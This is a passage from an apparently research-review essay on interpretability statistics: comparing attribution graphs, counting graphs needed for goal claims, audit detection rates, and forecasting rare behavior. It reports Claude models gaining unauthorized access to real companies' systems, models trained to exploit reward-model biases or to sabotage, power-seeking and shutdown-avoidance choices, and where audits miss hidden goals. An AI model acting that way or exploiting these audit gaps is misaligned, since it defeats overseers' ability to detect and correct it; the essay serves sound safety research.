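The two papers seem to disagree because they varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method. The wording and the sample of prompts, the two input choices in Mahale's study, mattered least. Fixing either one lowered the disagreement between statements by less than a percentage point, while fixing the measure of success lowered it by 14 points. Both studies are therefore consistent with changing the inputs within one task having little effect once the method is fixed.

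The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own frequency band. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy among the smallest was about 51%, which is close to guessing, so those circuits can't be interchangeable ways of doing the task.

Circuit quality doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance, but the agreement figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues do not. They report that pairs of circuits in their larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. If two circuits have accuracy p and their errors are unrelated, they agree on p² + (1 − p)² of examples. The circuits averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy on their own bands, so this formula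 gives agreement of 79–92%, almost exactly the reported range. The agreement figures alone therefore give little reason to think that these circuits fail on the same prompts.

The simplest way to reconcile the papers is to suppose that circuits found by different routes can share the computation that produces most correct answers but differ on the errors. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits reproduce a model's correct answers much better than its mistakes, which fits this explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues' case for a shared mechanism would then rest on their transfer and replacement tests, which Mahale did not repeat. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the papers also used different models and tasks. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied.

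Investigators who compare attribution graphs should use the same transcoder, pruning rule and grouping rule for every graph. They should also repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable set of choices to check whether the conclusion changes.

### Graphs that share a core

Two studies compared attribution graphs directly. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced graphs back from a linear probe instead of the usual output token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. The researchers studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

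Across 100 prompts for each concept, the graphs differed in their outer parts but shared a core. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6–21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers take this as evidence of one mechanism whose surroundings vary. But a random feature is a weak baseline, because most features are active on very few texts.

A shared core may also reflect something the prompts have in common other than the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs, but it responded almost equally to positive and negative texts, so it probably detects the kind of text and not the feeling. Another feature appeared in 71 of the reasoning graphs and none of the simple recall graphs, but it responds to either-or phrases such as "formal or casual", so it could reflect how the reasoning questions were worded. If an investigator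 traces only requests for feedback, a "request for feedback" feature will be in every graph, and its presence won't be evidence of flattery.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding one irrelevant word to a factual question, ranging from "please" to strong insults, changes the graph in three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Nodes sensitive to the added word became more active and influential, while the core reasoning nodes became less so, and the shift grew as the words became more insulting. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24% to 16% with the strongest insults, and by nearly as much with random words such as "banana". These drops occurred when the models had to answer in a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects on accuracy were smaller and mostly not significant.

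A Jaccard distance could miss a change like this because it counts only whether a part is present. The same mechanism may appear in both graphs but contribute most of the output on one prompt and very little on the other. Comparisons should therefore record which nodes the shared part contains and how much influence it has on each prompt.

### Rephrasings, other questions and a misleading group

The most direct way to test whether a mechanism carries over to another prompt is to intervene on the same parts there. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12 neurons. Yavuz was following up an example in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but used smaller models and different neurons, and did not trace the connections between the neurons.

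In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the two-step one. This made Qwen prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 cases, Llama in 10 of 11 and Gemma in 8 of 10. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

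The effect carried over to rephrasings but was much weaker on other questions. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and ranking the subsets by their effect gave nearly the same order for the original question and a rephrased one. On a scale where 1 means the correct answer has lost its whole lead over the intermediate one, the median effect was 1.5–1.9 on the question used to choose the neurons and 0.1–0.2 on the others.

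When the parts found on one prompt matter little on another, each question may have its own mechanism, or the model may be using the same steps with different features. Neurons that represent Simba have no role in a question about the Eiffel Tower, even if the model answers both questions in the same two steps. The Dallas and Oakland graphs had the same steps, although one ran through "Texas" features and the other through "California" features. Weak transfer of fixed parts is evidence against a shared mechanism only if those parts are supposed to do the same job on both prompts.

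Yavuz also found that, in many cases, two subsets of the chosen group with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. Among the questions where the whole group changed it, this was true in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. In such cases, two investigators could report entirely different neurons and both be right that changing them affects the answer.

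The other experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass all the usual checks and still mislead. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons' effects were close to additive. Zeroing them also worked on rephrased questions, and it cut the lead by 24% on ten new ones. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

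Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the answer hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needed, not information about Paris or Stockholm. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this because it tested only whether the selected neurons mattered, and they did.

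This replacement is a content-matched control. It gives the neurons values from a comparable prompt with different content, which keeps their activations normal but removes any information specific to the original prompt. In the two-step questions, values from other questions greatly reduced the right answer's lead, so those neurons were sensitive to content. Part of the earlier effect also came from disrupting the answer and did not depend on supplying Simba. All these figures are rough because there were at most 11 questions per model.

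### A procedure for comparing graphs

These studies suggest comparing overlap first, then testing transfer, and then adding content-matched controls. Overlap is easy to compute and needs no interventions, so it is a good way to form hypotheses about which prompts belong together. The investigator should write down the description of the mechanism and the rules for grouping features before computing the overlap between graphs, for both groups and single features. An overlap of 0.4, for example, means little until it is compared with the overlap between rephrasings of one request. Rephrasings should use the same mechanism, so their overlap shows how much graphs vary when nothing important has changed. Clustering the graphs then gives provisional prompt families, each with a representative graph.

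Transfer tests check whether the families really use different mechanisms. The investigator starts with the groups in one family's representative graph and suppresses or swaps the corresponding groups on prompts from another family, then does the same in the other direction. Where the prompts differ in content, as with Texas and California, the investigator should change the counterpart in the second graph. The tests should include pairs known to use different mechanisms, because if a test never shows a difference, its results are not evidence that two mechanisms are the same.

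The two results have to be read together:

| Overlap | Transfer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | One mechanism, or a signal common to all the prompts |
| Low | Strong | One mechanism with split features or interchangeable routes |
| High | Weak | The same parts doing different jobs, or playing a smaller role on some prompts |
| Low | Weak | Different mechanisms, or interventions that missed the counterparts |

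Content-matched controls help with the first row. Suppose the essay investigator finds a "the user wants praise" group in every graph, and suppressing it reduces praise on every prompt. A group that merely keeps the model's feedback fluent would produce the same results. To tell the two apart, the investigator can replace the group's activations with those from a similar request for criticism. If the group represents what the user wants, the model should start listing faults. If little changes, the group probably carries a signal common to all such requests. If the output only gets worse, the replacement may have disrupted the answer without changing what the model was responding to.

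The control can mislead when the supposed goal is constant. In the model trained to please its reward model, the main bias feature was active in every test conversation, so copying its activation from one conversation to another might change very little. That result would show that the feature alone does not determine which bias the model exploits, but the feature could still be relevant, because a lasting goal could also have a constant representation. The comparison has to vary something that should change the model's choice if the goal is real, such as which response the reward model would prefer.

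Nobody has run the whole procedure on attribution graphs of a large model. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of learned features are as variable as the ones they studied. In their Pythia models, the overlap between repeated searches tended to fall as the models grew, from 0.80 in the smallest to 0.39 in the largest, while transfer stayed high. If that pattern continues in larger models, overlap will be a poorer guide to whether two graphs show the same mechanism, and transfer tests will matter more.

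## Deciding how many graphs are enough

Once investigators can tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism, they can count how many graphs show it. How many they need depends on the claim. One sound graph is enough to show that something sometimes happens, such as "this model sometimes praises an essay because the user wrote it". A claim about a rate, such as "this happens on at least 80% of the feedback requests the website received in March", needs a random sample of those requests. No number of graphs can prove that the model always or never does something, because there are always more prompts, though one counterexample can refute it. Confirming cases only limit how common exceptions can be.

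The exception is a population small enough to check in full, such as the roughly 10,000 addition problems on which Ameisen and colleagues tested their features. Nobody can list every prompt on which a goal might affect a model's behavior.

The precision of an estimated rate depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the population. Suppose investigators trace 50 randomly chosen requests from March and find the mechanism in 45 of them, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from 79% to 96%, so the sample doesn't quite support a claim of "at least 80%". If they find it in 90 of 100, the interval narrows to 83–94%, which supports the claim. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many graphs.

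### When every graph shows the mechanism

Investigators often have a short run of graphs that all agree. Let q be the share of prompts in the population on which the mechanism does not operate. A random prompt shows the mechanism with probability 1 − q, so n random prompts all show it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, investigators can rule out every value of q that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

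q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random prompts, all showing the mechanism | Share of prompts that may still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 prompts, the bound is close to 3/n.

In the reward-model case, Lindsey and colleagues had three graphs. Even if they had drawn the three prompts at random, the mechanism could still have been missing from up to 63% of conversations. They chose the prompts because the model had misbehaved on them, so the graphs don't support even that weak bound. They also tested 100 short questions and statements, and the main bias feature was active in all of them, so the formula gives an upper limit of 3% for exceptions. That limit applies at most to short exchanges like the ones they tested, because the 100 were not a random draw from real use either.

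The bound reflects only what the count supports by itself, so it can seem too pessimistic when there are other reasons for confidence. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample doesn't worry that 95% of other samples might melt at a different temperature, because chemistry gives good reason to expect them to be alike. A model uses the same weights on every prompt, which is a similar but weaker reason to expect uniformity, as the mixed results on planned rhymes suggest. Anyone who claims more than the bound supports needs to explain where the extra confidence comes from.

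### Similar prompts count for less

The formula assumes that each prompt is an independent draw. Researchers often write a few templates and fill in different names or topics, and prompts from one template tend to give the same result. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

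where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If ρ is 0, prompts from the same template are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, they always give the same result.

Suppose investigators trace 100 prompts, 20 from each of five templates, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 9.5. If all 100 graphs show the mechanism, up to roughly 27% of prompts may still lack it, instead of 3%. More prompts from the same five templates would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 10 at this correlation. One prompt from each of 100 templates would give an effective number of 100.

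Investigators can't estimate ρ from a sample in which every graph shows the mechanism, because the results don't vary. They can estimate it from an earlier set of prompts with mixed results, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count templates instead of prompts. High values are plausible in some models, since Franco and colleagues found that Pythia-160M's circuits for one task grouped mainly by the prompts' wording. The correction also applies to samples from real conversation logs if a few heavy users sent many of the requests.

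### Misses and unseen mechanisms

A graph can miss a mechanism that the model used. Suppose investigators trace 100 random prompts and find no mechanism that serves a hidden goal. If such a mechanism operates on a fraction q of prompts and their method detects it in only a quarter of those cases, a random graph shows it with probability 0.25q. Finding none in 100 graphs puts that probability below about 3% with 95% confidence, so the mechanism could still operate on up to about 12% of prompts. The investigators would need about 400 graphs to get the same assurance as from 100 graphs that never missed the mechanism.

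This correction assumes that the misses are independent. If the transcoder has no feature for the relevant concept, every graph will miss the mechanism, and tracing more prompts won't help. For example, hundreds of graphs built from the generic-text features in the auditing game would probably all have lacked a node for the general idea of reward model biases.

Investigators also want to know whether they have found all the mechanisms behind a behavior. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed uses the mechanisms that have appeared exactly once, known as singletons:

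probability that the next graph shows a new mechanism ≈ singletons / graphs

If investigators trace 50 random prompts, assign one main mechanism to each graph and find six mechanisms that appear only once, the chance that the next graph shows a new mechanism is about 6/50, or 12%. This estimate comes from setting aside each graph in turn and checking whether its mechanism appears in the other 49. Exactly six graphs have a mechanism that doesn't.

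The estimate depends on how the investigators group mechanisms. If four of the six singletons are really one mechanism whose features the transcoder split, only two singletons remain and the estimate falls to 4%. Six is a small count, so the true probability could easily be half or twice the estimate. The estimate also doesn't distinguish one unseen mechanism that operates on 12% of prompts from a hundred rarer ones, or show whether any of them matters for the model's goals.

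### Claims that a goal is absent

An absence claim, such as "the model has no goal that involves deceiving its users", depends on how likely the investigation was to find the goal if it existed. Call this probability the detection rate, d. If the investigators find nothing, and never mistake a harmless model for a harmful one, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | nothing found) = P(goal) × (1 − d) / [P(goal) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(goal)]

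Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has such a goal, and that the investigation would find the goal 25% of the time if it existed. Finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' view that such a result should count only modestly. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% would take a detection rate of about 91%.

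The 25% chance of detection here applies to the whole investigation. If it applied separately to each graph, and the goal affected every prompt, the chance that 20 graphs all missed the goal would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and finding nothing would lower the probability that the model has the goal from 10% to about 0.04%. The two calculations differ only in whether the misses are independent. An investigator who reports "20 graphs and no sign of a goal" therefore needs a reason to think the method could have detected this goal.

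Detection rates also depend on the kind of goal. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had interpretability researchers spend several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that this work would probably have caught "coherent misaligned goals" that were active in a broad variety of contexts, but did not consider it likely to have caught forms of misalignment that were inactive in the contexts studied.

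A later Anthropic risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, treats the coherence of misalignment as a matter of degree, ranging from a single misaligned agent at work in most of the model's actions to one unusual prompt that occasionally triggers misaligned behavior. As a rough measure of coherence, the report suggests the share of possible inputs that perfect interpretability would show to trigger misaligned computation. A sample of graphs estimates this share, provided the sample covers the inputs that matter. A goal active on half of all prompts should show up in a few good graphs, while one active on a millionth of them almost certainly won't. The report argues that coherent misalignment is more dangerous, partly because a broader range of inputs is more likely to include the best opportunities to do harm.

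### Measuring detection rates

Researchers can estimate a detection rate by counting how often investigators identify planted goals or behaviors. To evaluate a tool, they compare investigators who have it with those who don't.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It investigated for 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any guess matched the planted behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target model and tool. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. By the formula above, finding nothing with that tool would lower a 10% probability to about 4.5%.

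These averages hide large differences between behaviors. With chat access alone, the investigator found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but undue deference to users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from an automated auditing tool called Petri, it found the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A claim that a model lacks a goal therefore needs a detection rate for that kind of goal.

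Several features of the experiment limit how far its rates generalize. Ten guesses make success easier, and the investigator knew that every model had something to find. The test included no clean models, so the results don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm. A stronger investigator with more time might do better, though. None of the tools produced attribution graphs, so AuditBench doesn't provide a detection rate for them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools in a similar way, says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviors that arise naturally.

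Anthropic has tested its own audits in the same way, but on so few models that the results are uncertain. In one exercise, its automated audit identified 7 of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly, a rate with a 95% interval of about 40% to 89%. In another, a person working with an AI agent found all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. By the formula for unbroken runs, an audit that catches all three might still miss up to 63% of such models.

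The Mythos Preview report describes an audit that missed misbehavior researchers had trained into a model. The model misbehaved only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actions did catch the behavior. Anthropic says this fits its view that its audits may miss behavior that is rare or absent in the situations they cover.

Real incidents have also exposed this weakness. In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company's audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". None of those audits had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted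 scope, so the detection rate for that situation was close to zero however many other tests the company ran.

The search for incidents had a similar problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed could have involved internet access, and found three incidents. Its selection method had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The final search is far more reassuring than the first, mainly because it covered a broader population, but Claude would not have reviewed any incident that the first filter missed.

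### The cost of tracing, by hand and by machine

Suppose a model shows some behavior on one prompt in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, investigators need a random sample of n prompts, where (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n is about 3 million. If they trace every prompt and find nothing, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the behavior occurs on fewer than one prompt in a million. If tracing catches only a quarter of cases, they would need 12 million prompts.

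Reading one graph by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours, so 3 million graphs would take 6 million hours, or about 3,000 years of full-time work. Researchers have therefore started to automate the slowest step, grouping and labeling features.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe the grouping procedure that Friedman and Song adopted. For the Dallas question, its test prompts include "A state in the United States is Texas". The procedure puts a feature that is always most active on "Texas" into a "Texas" group, and a feature that is most active on whichever word comes just before "capital" into a "say capital" group.

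They tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B by suppressing the features for one state and boosting those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for groups that people had labeled and none for random features. Boosting the most influential features regardless of their meaning succeeded for 6. But success varied by subject. Swaps worked for 78% of pairs in questions about who wrote a book, 73% for state capitals, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. These figures count a swap as successful if any of several combinations of features worked, after a search for a suitable strength. Random features tested the same way succeeded for at most 8% of pairs.

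*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, which gives GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and asks it to sort the features into groups. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a denser one. At those prices, labeling 3 million graphs would cost between $150,000 and $1.8 million, plus the cost of computing the graphs and checking the results.

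On 100 two-step questions about capitals, their method found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 cases. A person who checked the other three graphs found the step in two of them. On 15 graphs that people had also labeled, another model recognized the texts that activated a group's features about equally well from the method's labels and from the people's. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. The capitals test measured how well the method finds a step that the researchers already expected, on questions of similar form. That is a different task from finding a goal that nobody has thought of.

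Patel and colleagues tried something closer to that. They traced 1,000 sentence openings from Wikipedia and had a model rate how interesting each labeled graph was. They read the top ten themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the traced model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active even though the text had not mentioned water, so the model seems to have been preparing to name a river.

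This is a promising way to generate hypotheses, but two in 1,000 is not an estimate of how common such graphs are, because nobody read the other 990. If the researchers read 60 of those at random and found nothing interesting, up to 5% of the remaining graphs, or about 48, could still be interesting. Investigators who use an automatic reader to search for a hidden goal need to check a random sample of the graphs it rejects. Otherwise, the low price per graph lets them search many graphs, but they won't know what share of the relevant ones the reader detects.

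### Forecasting rare behavior

Counting how often a behavior occurred makes every prompt without it look equally reassuring, though some may have come close to producing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference between prompts to predict behavior that is too rare to appear in testing.

The researchers start with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the behavior. A prompt that gets a safe answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. They calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, or by sampling many responses to the prompt. They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

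Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Under one of its standard patterns, the Gumbel distribution, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, where p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, so −ln p is 6.9. The worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1%, so −ln p is 4.6, a third lower. If −ln p keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 3.1 for 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%. A developer might therefore see no misbehavior in a test of 1,000 prompts, yet could expect a prompt that produces it about one time in eight among the first 100,000 the model handles. In practice, Jones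 and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

They tested the forecasts on whether Claude models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information, using at most 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

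A second set of tests is closer to the question of goals. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy important information to an outside location. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

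Measuring rare elicitation probabilities by ordinary sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The researchers steer the model toward the harmful behavior, so that it occurs often, and sample from the steered version. They then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. For example, if the steered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful response, that response counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence.

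Forecasting has limits that matter for claims about goals. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, although they think it could extend further. They assumed that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, but note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt. Backdoors would be particularly hard to forecast, because prompts without the trigger may show no trend to extrapolate. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

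The method forecasts a model's outputs but doesn't explain them. A forecast that one system prompt in 50,000 will make the model choose power doesn't show whether a goal, a role or a habit is responsible. Investigators can still use the method to decide which prompts to trace. The ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities are natural candidates, because the mechanism is most likely to be visible on those prompts.

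### Treating findings as statistical estimates

The formulas above treat a graph as a measurement that can be wrong and a set of graphs as a sample. Interpretability researchers haven't usually reported their findings this way, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that they should. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

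The paper collects similar results from AI. Sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a random network predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative.

Checking a model for many possible goals makes a false alarm more likely. If investigators check a harmless model for 20 goals, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest correction lowers the allowed false-alarm rate for each check to 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%. It works only if the investigators report all 20 checks, including those that found nothing.

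*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and only some of them improve with more data:

- Estimation error comes from limited samples and arbitrary settings. More graphs reduce it, and confidence intervals show how much remains.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when no set of transcoder features captures a computation.
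- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The two essay-reviewing models with identical graphs are an example.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when researchers measure one thing and report another. In the reward-model case, "the feature was active in 100 of 100 conversations" is a measurement, and "the model is thinking about the biases all the time" is a broader claim.

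The paper describes non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several explanations, as the deepest problem. It recommends that researchers report all of those explanations instead of picking one. Narrowing the range of questions won't help, because fewer questions rule out fewer explanations. Researchers need additional questions for which the explanations predict different answers, such as what the essay models do when a user asks for faults.

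It also calls for testing each finding against a null model, a comparison system in which the explanation should not hold. Researchers could scramble the network's weights, shuffle the labels or use an earlier checkpoint from training. Twenty random comparisons can be enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/(20 + 1), or 4.8%. For a goal that seems to come from the last stage of training, the most informative null would probably be the same model before that stage. If readers who don't know which model they have been given find "wants approval" circuits equally often in both, the graphs are not evidence that the last stage produced the goal.

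Some researchers see less need for statistics. One objection is that these failures belong to particular methods and better methods will fix them. *The Dead Salmons* replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical. Lindsey and colleagues compare their approach to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and think qualitative investigation is the best way to judge a method's value. The two positions are partly compatible, because *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Most published attribution graphs are exploratory in this sense. A claim that a model has or lacks a certain goal tests a hypothesis, so it should come with an error rate.

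## Finding evidence beyond the traced prompts

Investigators will never build attribution graphs for most of the situations that a goal claim covers. They can still learn something about those situations, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

### Weights that are the same on every prompt

The part of a connection that runs directly through the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues call it the virtual weight. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, it is

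V(s→t) = (the sum of what s writes to the layers before t) · (what t reads)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. It is large when s writes in the direction that t responds to. Researchers can calculate it for every pair of features without running any prompts. A full table of virtual weights would be a wiring diagram of the replacement model, and researchers could then base claims about the model's mechanisms on that diagram instead of a sample of graphs.

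Interference makes the diagram very hard to read. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some connection. Many large virtual weights join features that are never active together on real text, so they never affect an output. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a "say a game name" feature by size, many of the strongest led to features with no clear relation to games.

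Their corrections multiply each virtual weight by a statistic about how often the two features are active together. If a(s) and a(t) are the activations and E is the average over a large body of text, the expected residual attribution is

ERA = V(s→t) × E[a(s), counted only where t is active]

This is the average strength of the direct connection across all the text. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the researchers also weight each case by how active the target is. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

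TWERA = V(s→t) × E[a(t) × a(s)] / E[a(t)]

In an invented example, a "praise the work" feature in the essay-reviewing model is active on 10 tokens out of 100. Its activation is 5 on half of those 10 tokens and 1 on the other half. Three earlier features connect to it.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Where it is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Train timetables" | 0.9 | Only where "praise the work" is inactive | 0 | 0 |
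| "The user wrote this" | 0.3 | Activation 2 on the five strong tokens | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| "End of a list" | 0.3 | Activation 2 on the five weak tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The train timetables feature ranks first by raw weight. ERA removes it but ranks the other two features equally, while TWERA ranks "the user wrote this" clearly first. For that feature, the average product of the activations is 5 × 5 × 2 / 100 = 0.5 and the target's average activation is 0.3. Its raw weight is also 0.3, so its TWERA weight is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.5.

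When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, which corrects for interference, many more of them made sense. But TWERA also gives high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights because the two features often occur together, so the ranking partly reflects the subjects that appear in the text.

TWERA also handles inhibition badly. Suppose a "the user wants criticism" feature has a virtual weight of −0.9 to "praise the work" and always switches it off. The two are never active together, so both corrections score the connection zero, just as they do for train timetables. This connection is what would distinguish a model that seeks approval from one that praises everything. A connection that matters only in rare situations also scores low if the target is usually active for other reasons. The raw weights include these connections, but they are hard to tell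 apart from the interference. The corrected weights describe the text that supplied the statistics, which is again a sample.

### Ten thousand additions

The other remedy for interference is to study only the features that are active in one small domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran their small 18-layer model on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, kept the 2,931 features active on at least ten of them, and examined the virtual weights among those features. Most of the connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59.

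"Add" features detect one of the two numbers being added, or a property of it such as ending in 6. They feed lookup features, such as the 6 + 9 feature that the researchers at first mislabeled. Lookup features in turn feed "sum" features, which represent properties of the answer. The weights show that a feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from both the 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 lookup features. A graph of either problem alone could not show this.

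The lookup step is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold, so it cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature were meant to detect a sum of 5 this way. Its total input across 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would equal its total input across 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for at least one of the other two, whose sums are 4 and 6.

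The features each followed a partial rule for addition rather than forming a single program, and almost none represented the full answer until the final layers. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features on 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98. Other features still supplied the tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the "ends in 9" features are suppressed, but the model answered 91, so this kind of explanation is only approximate even in arithmetic.

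A claim about a model's goals could summarize many partial rules, as "the model adds correctly" does. That summary is true, but no single feature corresponds to it. A model might likewise tend to win its users' approval through the combined effect of many rules.

Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found global connections hard to understand. They had some success with features for harmful requests, which receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. Besides interference, the main obstacle is attention, because virtual weights leave out everything that passes between tokens. Researchers could calculate a weight for every attention head, but they would still need to know when each head attends to what, and they would miss information that passes through several heads in turn. The weights also belong to the replacement model, and the original model may reach the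 same outputs in another way.

### Predicting an untraced prompt from the weights

Corrected weights can still give useful predictions about individual features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary test on the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features both responded to text about green and promoted words related to green, but only one changed the answer when suppressed, from "Green" to "Red". The features' strongest downstream connections by TWERA explained the difference. The influential feature led to features for naming colors, while the other led to features for the hexadecimal color codes used in web design.

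If that was right, the second feature should matter when someone asks for the hexadecimal value of green. Suppressing it on that question changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. The prediction made from the weights held on a new prompt.

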